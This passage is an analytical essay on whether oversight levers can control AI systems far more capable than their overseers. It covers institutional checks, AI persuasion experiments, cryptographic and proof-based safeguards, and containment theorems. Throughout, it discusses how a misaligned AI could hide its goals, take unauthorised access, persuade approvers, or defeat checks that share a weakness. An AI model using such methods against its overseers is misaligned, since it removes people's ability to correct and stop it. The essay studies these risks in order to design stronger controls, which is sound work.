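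Before people can lose control of an AI, its capability has to turn into power. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to treat that step as unstoppable and put their hopes in alignment, which means giving the system goals that keep it from using its power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the step itself. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think a system could keep getting better at planning without becoming harder to stop, as long as people didn't give it more access.

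Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be careful about access because mistakes are expensive. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and steals them, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Something similar has happened with self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results. It lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of why it fell behind. The regulators only had to see that Cruise's cars were unsafe, not understand its software.

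But unlike Cruise's cars, a misaligned system waiting for its chance would be trying to look safe. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that defenders can look inside the system and use other AI to help. That is a real advantage over dealing with human fraud, where the victim can't inspect the fraudster's brain. They concede that its value depends on how well people learn to interpret the system's internals, and this is harder if the system is far more capable than the tools examining it.

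A system might also take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's rogue agent did at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen the defences that already protect against human attackers, so that a system can't easily use its skill to gain access. Their claim therefore depends partly on computer security holding up, and capability matters a great deal there.

### How quickly people grant power

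Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to grant AI power slowly. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the least cautious users determine how quickly this happens. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI at least several times a week.

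In July 2025, an update led Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to call itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, Grok should have lost much of its influence after such a public failure.

These examples show that people let AI influence their decisions faster than institutions give it formal authority. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still signs the prescription, so the formal lever is intact. But if the doctor nearly always follows the advice, the signature provides little protection.

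In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues expect more of AI but keep the argument about institutions. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected.

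The "growing chasm" they see between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks also matters for oversight. In the first results of their own tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. If the gap lasts, AI systems may become excellent at finding software flaws but remain clumsy at steering a ministry through a two-year approval process. Institutional levers would then hold up better than digital ones. But the tests measure today's agents on one kind of open-ended work, and talking an official into signing something may be much easier than writing a good paper.

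They want to speed up slow processes such as drug testing so that people benefit from AI sooner. This also creates a problem for oversight, because a slow approval process gives people time to notice a danger and a chance to refuse. Reformers can speed up testing and keep the power to refuse, but each step they remove entirely is one fewer that a misaligned system has to get past.

### Control without alignment

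Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, continuous monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and giving each system only the access its job requires to having a person approve everything an AI does. They expect that person to end up approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose business to a less careful rival. Many of the controls they prefer would work the same way whatever the system's goals were.

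The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they buy time to find something better. It expects them to fail against a much more capable system, and cites computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but nothing protects them from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The CIA, which faces opponents of that kind, has excellent computer security but still has to worry that its employees might be Russian spies. The AI Futures Project argues that people similarly need to know whose side a superintelligence is on.

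A useful AI is comparable to an employee because it works inside an organisation and has some of the organisation's access. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994, despite working among colleagues whose job was to detect such spying. As well as relying on loyalty, intelligence agencies limit what each employee can see, so that one traitor can't betray everything.

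The comparison with Mossad works less well. Mossad is dangerous partly because a state gives it money, passports and thousands of staff. A system with Mossad's cunning but access only to a hospital's head scans could do much less. So the analogy holds only if the system has already turned its capability into power, which is the step Narayanan and Kapoor hope to block.

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both camps. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as datacentres or nuclear weapons. But Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help people manage AI's effects, while the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly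 superhuman.

The disagreement is about how large a gap the controls can withstand and how soon anyone will build a system that far ahead. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. They therefore reject claim C for the systems they think people can foresee, but they don't claim that institutional levers would survive an unbounded gap.

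### How people control experts

People routinely oversee others who know far more than they do. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works only because the two sides think in broadly similar ways and neither is hopelessly outmatched. Rost calls this condition cognitive comparability. Theorists of government have always taken it for granted, because every government so far has consisted of humans.

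Central banks show how the less expert side can stay in charge. Most legislators couldn't set an interest rate sensibly, so they leave the job to specialists and keep three checks on them. The bank publishes its minutes, its officials answer questions in the legislature, and politicians choose who runs it next. These checks are largely independent, so legislators can still question the officials if the minutes are too hard to follow, and politicians can still replace them if their answers are evasive. Legislators also have economists to advise them, and anyone can compare the inflation rate with the bank's target.

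Rost's other main example is the Roman dictatorship. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could give one man full authority for up to six months, on condition that he preserved the constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in 16 days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because the dictator's advantage was limited, he belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and he would suffer if he didn't.

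The Roman dictatorship later failed even without a large gap in ability. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, after his army had defeated his rivals. Many senators understood what he was doing, but they could not enforce the time limit because he commanded the soldiers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on power, but it is also a warning to anyone who relies on their approach, because Rome had given Caesar his command years earlier for reasons that seemed good at the time.

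Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Publishing its reasoning might not help, because people might be unable to follow it even with full access. Questioning the system wouldn't help either if nobody could judge its answers. Officials could still vote to replace it, but they might not know when to, and it might be able to get around their decision. Unlike the same three checks on a central bank, which can fail separately, these all fail together because each depends on the overseers being able to judge the system's performance for themselves.

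This conclusion is partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap "radical" once the overseers' ability to judge is too weak to sustain the checks, so the checks can't survive a radical gap. The argument includes no estimate of how far ahead a system has to be for that to happen. More importantly, it shows that checks which look separate may all depend on the overseers' ability to judge.

Some checks depend less than others on understanding the subject. Citizens who know nothing about monetary policy can still see prices rising. Rost objects that a very capable system could anticipate the measures people use to judge it and shape the results. This is a serious problem when the system influences both the outcome and the measurement, but less so when an independent body measures something simple. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results.

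Rost also assumes that the system tries to fulfil its mandate, and says that governance is irrelevant if it doesn't. Checks that fail with a well-meaning system would presumably work no better with a misaligned one, which would have a reason to exploit their weaknesses. But in Rost's scenario people have already given the system public authority, so the argument applies less to a system that people never gave such authority.

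People might give an AI system authority gradually. Rost expects legislatures to hand more responsibilities to a system that does well, and crises to push it beyond its mandate, with approval coming afterwards. If a legislature handed over a tenth of its remaining decisions each year, the system would make about 65% of all its decisions after ten years. Each transfer could be lawful and popular. This may be the hardest problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the more capable a system is, the more reason people have to give it power. They expect businesses to keep AI under control because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors, but a misaligned system biding its time might make very few.

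### Five checks with one weakness

Dividing authority is an old way to make a lever harder to defeat. Suppose five bodies must each approve an AI system before it can run a power grid, and each wrongly approves a dangerous system half the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five approve it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, compared with 50% for a single body.

Now suppose all five bodies rely on the same safety report, which exposes them to a common-cause failure. If the report is misleading half the time, and they believe it whenever it is, all five fail together half the time and are no better than one body.

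Most real arrangements lie somewhere in between. Let c be the probability that a shared weakness defeats every check at once. Otherwise, each check fails independently with probability q. The probability that all n checks fail is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

The table keeps each check's overall failure rate at 50% by setting q to (0.5 − c)/(1 − c).

| Chance that the shared weakness defeats every check | All five checks fail | All ten checks fail |
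| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 12% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Doubling the number of checks makes them about 30 times safer if they are independent, but hardly helps if they share a weakness. Testing each check separately would not reveal a shared weakness, because each check fails half the time in every row. Finding it requires testing whether the same deception gets past several checks at once.

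Rost's argument implies that a growing capability gap can create such a weakness. Suppose three of the five checks require people to understand the system's reasoning, while the other two are a spending cap and a permission that expires every six months. At a small gap, each check fails half the time, independently of the others, so all five fail together about 3% of the time. At a gap so large that nobody can follow the reasoning, the first three always fail. If the other two still fail independently half the time, the combined failure rate rises to 25%. Adding ten more committees to study the reasoning would leave the rate at 25%, but adding one independent check that doesn't depend on understanding it, and that also fails half the time, would halve the rate.

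It also matters whether people need agreement to permit something or to stop it. If any one of five bodies can halt a dangerous system and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, they halt it about 97% of the time. If all five have to agree to halt it, they do so about 3% of the time. Many institutions make action difficult on purpose to prevent rash decisions, but this makes them poorly suited to stopping a system in an emergency. Kennedy's emergency-button bill stalled in the Senate because one colleague objected.

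Letting any one body refuse also blocks more harmless requests. If each of the five independently refuses a harmless request 10% of the time, at least one blocks it about 41% of the time. Companies that keep losing harmless projects will press for exemptions, and a misaligned system could benefit from an exemption without having asked for it.

### Persuasion as the shared weakness

In Luuk's simulation, approval gates delayed even a perfect searcher, but none of the agents could persuade anyone to open one. In practice, a person usually makes the final approval decision. A sufficiently persuasive system could therefore get past committees, licences and courts, defeating many separate institutional levers at once. It could also keep people from noticing a problem or from acting on it once they had.

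Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human persuaders are already near the limit of what is possible. The AI Futures Project accepts that there is some limit but sees no reason to think it is at the human level. It argues that someone who had never left a small village wouldn't have predicted a speaker like Ronald Reagan.

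The largest experiments so far concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, such as one about immigration or health care, before and after the conversation. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

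Bigger models were more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 percentage points to how far a model moved opinions. At that rate, gaining eight points would take about 100,000 times as much computing power. But computing power alone is a poor guide to how persuasive future systems will be, because developers can also improve a model in other ways after its initial training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the version from the previous August, although the two were thought to be the same size.

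The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, though not everything they supplied was true. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion.

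None of this compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

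| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, with the AI limited to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The AI beat every group when it could write freely. Even the best individual debater scored about four points lower. AI can therefore exceed human persuasive ability in written conversations about policy, and the AI Futures Project was right about this.

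The last row of the table helps explain why the AI won. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it write short messages at a human pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply rather than from better wording.

### What the experiments say about a ceiling

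That tie could mean that nobody can be much more persuasive than the best humans with the same number of words, or models from 2025 and early 2026 may just have happened to be about as good as coached debaters. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the test with much more capable models. The opinion scale also has its own ceiling, because agreement can't rise above 100, so results could level off even if models were still becoming more persuasive.

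Other results from 2026 are mixed on whether more capable models are more persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were generally much more persuasive, while weaker ones sometimes hardened people's original views. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. But models of roughly the same generation differed a lot. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over about 17% of participants and Grok 4 about 11%, after adjusting for changes in a control group. Instructions to rely on information made Claude more persuasive and GPT-5 less persuasive. Persuasiveness probably doesn't rise with general capability along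 a single curve, which makes it hard to extrapolate to a superintelligence.

We can learn even less from the experiments about persuading someone to give up an oversight lever. Most participants had little to lose by changing their minds about policy, whereas an official who disables a safeguard might lose a job or go to prison. Hackenburg and Wagner's team did test a decision that cost participants something, and found that AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity voluntarily. Their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests remains largely untested.

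It may also be the wrong prediction to rely on, because a system doesn't have to convince officials to harm themselves. It can try to convince them that approving its request is safe, responsible and good for their careers. They would then believe they were acting in their own interests, as victims of investment fraud do. But the people who hold levers have some advantages over survey participants. They can consult colleagues, wait a week or refuse to discuss the matter with the system at all.

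*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests another defence. OpenAI's o3 model persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, but when information about the target was hidden, it did worse than they did against a program that responded rationally. People may be easier to persuade than such a program. A rule that leaves officials no discretion, such as a permission that always expires after six months, gives a persuader fewer decisions to influence. The system could still try to persuade whoever has the power to change the rule, but that usually takes longer and involves more people.

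Institutions can also limit how a system communicates with the people who approve its requests. In the 2026 experiments, restricting the AI to human speed and message length reduced its effect on opinions by about 30%. A regulator could accept one short written request and refuse any live conversation. This rule would be easy to apply and would not require insight into the system's thinking. However, the remaining effect was still large, and a more capable system might achieve more with each word.

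Such limits don't affect the advice officials seek out themselves. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of misleading each of five approvers, all of whom must agree. If they judge independently, it misleads all five about 0.03% of the time. If they all consult the same AI assistant, and that assistant is the misaligned system or a copy of it, the figure could be 20%. Using assistants from different companies would help only to the extent that the assistants didn't share flaws or cooperate with one another.

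## Protections proved against an opponent with unlimited computing power

A persuasive system can mislead officials because they have to judge what it tells them, but some protections don't depend on anyone's judgment of what it says. Cryptographers design ways to keep messages secret and to check where they came from. Since the 1940s they have had an exact version of the unbounded gap, in which the opponent can do any amount of computation instantly. No physical machine could match this opponent, so a protection that holds against it also holds against a superintelligence, provided the real situation meets the conditions of the proof.

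### Why no computer can break a one-time pad

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that a cipher called the one-time pad is secure against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose a regulator wants to send the order STOP to a datacentre without an eavesdropper learning the order. The regulator and the datacentre already share a secret key of random letters, XMCK. The regulator numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds the key to the message one letter at a time, subtracting 26 from any total above 25.

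| | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | S (18) | T (19) | O (14) | P (15) |
| Key | X (23) | M (12) | C (2) | K (10) |
| Encrypted message | P (15) | F (5) | Q (16) | Z (25) |

The eavesdropper sees only PFQZ. The datacentre subtracts the key and recovers STOP.

An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try all 26⁴ = 456,976 possible keys, but this doesn't help. The key XMCK turns PFQZ back into STOP, the key TFIG turns it into WAIT, and every other string of four letters also has exactly one key that produces it. Since all keys are equally likely, PFQZ was equally likely to appear whatever the message was. An eavesdropper who thought there was a 30% chance of STOP before seeing PFQZ should still think so afterwards. In general,

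P(message | encrypted message) = P(message)

The eavesdropper learns the length of the message and nothing else. More computation can't extract information that isn't there.

Shannon's proof applies only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. If someone encrypts two messages with the same key, subtracting one encrypted message from the other removes the key and leaves the difference between the original messages, which can be enough to work out both. During the Second World War, the Soviet producers of one-time pads duplicated thousands of pages, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

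For an oversight lever, secrecy usually matters less than knowing that an order is genuine, and random keys can help with that too. Suppose an approval gate opens only when someone enters a random 20-digit code that works once. A system that knows nothing about the code has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of guessing it, however intelligent it is. On the Elo scale, that gives the guard a fixed lead of 8,000 points. Like perfect play in the counting game, the code limits how much a stronger player can gain from its skill, but here the limit leaves that player almost no chance of winning.

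Such codes would suit Mark Nitzberg's suggestion that datacentre chips run only while they receive a message from the authorities every minute. A year's supply is about 10.5 million digits, which fits on a cheap memory card. A system that guessed once a minute all year would have less than a one in 100 trillion chance of guessing a code correctly. But the device that checks the codes needs its own copy and has to keep it where the system can't read it.

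### Catching an all-powerful liar

Checking a superior opponent's answers looks harder than keeping a secret from it, because the opponent may know things that people can't work out for themselves. In the 1980s, computer scientists discovered that a weak verifier can sometimes check the answers of a prover with unlimited computing power by questioning it. They called this an interactive proof.

The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by presenting the renaming. Showing that they aren't is harder, because a graph with 30 points has about 2.7 × 10³² possible renamings to rule out. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the verifier to avoid checking them:

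1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier renames that graph's points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin.

If the graphs are different, the prover can try every renaming and always answer correctly. If the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so the prover can only guess the result of the coin flip, and the verifier has a 1/2 chance of catching the lie in each round. A lying prover's chance of passing 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and its chance of passing 40 is about one in a trillion.

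Like the users of a one-time pad, the verifier has a random secret that the opponent can't calculate from what it receives. If the prover could see the coin, it could lie successfully every time.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several colleagues, showed that this method works for any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Solving the problem could take longer than the age of the universe. People could therefore use some answers from a system they don't trust, and proposals to oversee AI through debate start from a similar idea. But the question has to be precise. No such protocol exists for "Is this policy good for the country?", because nobody can state exactly what would make an answer correct.

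### Protections that rest on hard problems

One-time pads are rare because people have to share a key in advance that is as long as everything they will ever send. Most cryptography uses short keys and relies on some problem being hard to solve. In the RSA system, for example, the user publishes the product of two large primes and keeps the primes secret. Factoring 8,051 into 83 and 97 takes a few minutes by hand, but the work grows enormously as the numbers get longer.

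An opponent attacking RSA already has all the information it needs, so unlimited computing power would let it break RSA immediately. RSA is safe only while attackers have too little computing power and no fast enough method.

More computing power and better software produced a new factoring record in September 2026. Weis (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to factor a 270-digit challenge number on 19 September, and gives its two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that this was the second record in 16 days.

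Factoring RSA-896 set a record but refuted no assumption. The assumption was that the work grows very quickly with a number's length, and nobody had assumed that numbers of 896 binary digits would stay safe. Real RSA keys usually have 2,048 binary digits, which Ivezic still considers out of reach for ordinary computers. By the usual rough formula for the best known method, factoring one takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or roughly a trillion GPU-years.

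In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about how many steps certain problems require. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades of very small improvements, researchers adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower either exponent, and used them to argue that many other problems were hard as well. The new methods take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP.

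A research version of Claude found the underlying algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked it to check and improve some cryptographic designs whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Without human input, it instead found a faster way to solve that problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, simplified and strengthened the AI's result. An Anthropic model then verified the main theorems in the proof-checking language Lean.

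The practical gain is tiny. For 3SUM, the lower exponent saves a factor of n^0.0008, which reaches ten only when the list has 10^1250 numbers. The new method also has enormous fixed overhead.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted another assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to find true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Самойлова (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that Anthropic's models independently reached the same result. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination of values unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

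In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the problems behind post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the attack. A group of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that using it against even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. But if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed.

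The most serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies didn't name the schemes or publish their methods. The post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

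| 2026 | Result | Assumption refuted | Practical effect so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | Factoring of RSA-896 | None | Numbers of that length are no longer safe |
| October | Faster 3SUM and shortest paths | That the exponents 2 and 3 are the lowest possible | None |
| October | Faster search for values that satisfy logical conditions | Exponential Time Hypothesis | None on any problem a computer can store |
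| November | Quantum attack on structured lattices | Expected growth of security against quantum computers | None on current standards |
| December | Weaknesses in internet cryptography | Undisclosed | Earlier replacement of existing systems |

These results support the pessimists. AI found several faster methods in one autumn, although experts had searched for decades and their failure had seemed good evidence that none existed. People can't safely assume that a lever that depends on a problem being hard will hold against a system much better at mathematics than they are. But these results don't weaken a one-time pad or the graph protocol, because neither depends on a problem being hard.

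CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different kinds of mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly. An AI that was exceptionally good at mathematics might still break all of the combined schemes.

### Basing control on mathematical proof

Proof can also restrict what a machine does. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro, who made the chess-robot argument about self-protection, propose basing the control of advanced AI on proof. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

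In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people write a rule in formal language, and an AI writes code along with a proof that the code obeys the rule. A simple program checks the proof, and the hardware runs only code that passes. Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but checking one takes very little. One existing checker is only 300 lines long. The AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker, so people don't have to trust the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the scheme first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

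In 2023 they thought the hard part was writing the code and the proofs. People had done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, as the computer-checked version of Alman and Vassilevska Williams's theorems shows. This makes the proposal more practical but doesn't answer the main objections.

One objection is that a proof covers a mathematical model of a device, not the device itself. In 2018 researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak secrets through small timing differences, which many proofs about software did not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that models of physical hardware are approximations and list bounding the errors as an open problem.

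Yampolskiy argues that even if people built a safe system, they couldn't prove it safe, and quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that such a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. That seems unlikely to matter for a circuit breaker, which doesn't depend on undiscovered physics. But if there is a 5% chance that a proof's model of the world omits something a system can exploit, even a flawless proof leaves up to a 5% chance of failure.

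These protections also depend on the people who control them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they want secure hardware to decide when a dangerous action may go ahead. Because the rules will need updating as circumstances change, they suggest more hardware to enforce a procedure for changing them, such as a vote. An AI that persuaded enough voters would still get the rule it wanted, and the hardware would enforce it. People can also make a safeguard useless without any help from an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000.

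The hardest objection is that some rules can't be formalised. A bank can easily formalise "never transfer more than $10,000 a day", but not "never make a transfer that harms anyone", because nobody has a formal definition of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro set aside rules like "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with clearer ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That order is sensible, but a misaligned system could obey the clear rules and still do harm, for example by funding something terrible with transfers that stay within the bank's daily limit.

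Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must violate safety, and a powerful enough AI may well find it. This argument comes close to the universal exploitability premise, and the 20-digit code shows what is wrong with it. A lucky guess is a sequence of events that would open the gate, so nobody can prove that the gate will never open for a system without the code. But the system has almost no chance of guessing correctly. In such a case, people need a proof that failure is extremely unlikely, and Tegmark and Omohundro do call for research on proofs of that kind.

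### The theorem that no program can detect all harm

A mathematical result also appears to support the pessimists. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

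Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

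Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the problem of detecting harm:

1. Suppose a harm checker could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise never reaches the harmful part.
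4. The harm checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. No program can determine that for every T and I, so the harm checker can't exist.

They also assume that a superintelligence could run any computer program, with the state of the whole world as input. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

The reduction is correct, but it doesn't show that people can't stop a particular system. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but not a correct answer about a given program. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle called the busy beaver, which asks how much a simple machine of a given size can write before it stops. No general method can solve it for all sizes. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five internal states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the last of them and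 proved that no five-state machine can beat the one that had held the record since 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps.

Under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, a control strategy has to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. An operator who cuts the power on suspicion fails this test because the program might be harmless, but the power cut still stops a harmful one. The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A checker that blocks every program it can't prove safe never lets a harmful one through, as long as its definition of harm is right. It also blocks some harmless programs, which may be acceptable.

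Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think the restrictions would stop a superintelligence from helping with problems like epidemics and poverty. But people can restrict and check the system's output instead of its program. A railway could let a superintelligence design its timetable by any method, then use a simple program to check that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track at the same time. That check would rule out scheduled collisions, though not every harm a timetable could cause.

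Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether what they compute has a given property, unless all of them have it or none do. They apply the theorem to whether a program harms people and even to whether it is intelligent. Fox (2024) finds in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem doesn't generally settle whether a machine has such traits, so it may be logically possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained. Fox thinks people may well be able to prove, for some designs, that they can switch the system off.

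Fox also points out that no machine, however intelligent, is likely ever to compute what Turing machines can't. This limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to its overseers. If safeguards can be arbitrary programs, a superintelligence can't have a method that determines whether each one contains a flaw. This gives little assurance about any particular safeguard, because finding one flaw doesn't require a general method.

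### How far the guarantees reach

Claim A is that every lever can be defeated if the gap is large enough. The guarantees show that this is false for narrow tasks that people can state formally. A system has only a tiny chance of reading a properly encrypted message, guessing a 20-digit code or getting a false answer past 20 rounds of the graph protocol, and that chance is the same at every gap.

But these tasks are only parts of a lever, because people still have to notice a problem and decide to act. In the earlier example of a system that hid well, shutdown usually failed because people rarely noticed the danger. Making the final step mathematically certain instead of 99% reliable would raise the overall chance of success only from 17.8% to 18%.

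A guarantee is more useful at a gate that stays shut by default, because the gate then works even if nobody suspects the system. A system that can't guess the code has to persuade someone who holds it, tamper with the device that checks it, or find a route with no gate. Any of these may be possible if the capability gap is large enough, so claim A remains open for the lever as a whole. But the designers know which people and devices they have to protect, and they can keep the number of each small.

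Guarantees also make a confined system more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI buried in concrete safe but useless. An AI that could only submit mathematical proofs to a checker would be much more useful, and people could rely on its theorems without trusting it. They would still have to be careful about which theorems they asked for, because a correct proof can show how to break a code that protects a power grid, and the checker would accept it. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the weaknesses they found for a similar reason.

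## Levers that do not depend on outmatching the system

A 20-digit code still has to stop a system that is trying to get past it. People wouldn't need to outmatch the system if it didn't want to resist them, if complying served its goals better than resisting, or if nobody had built it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would let people switch it off. In their game, a robot with an action in mind can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans to do and wait, leaving the human free to stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

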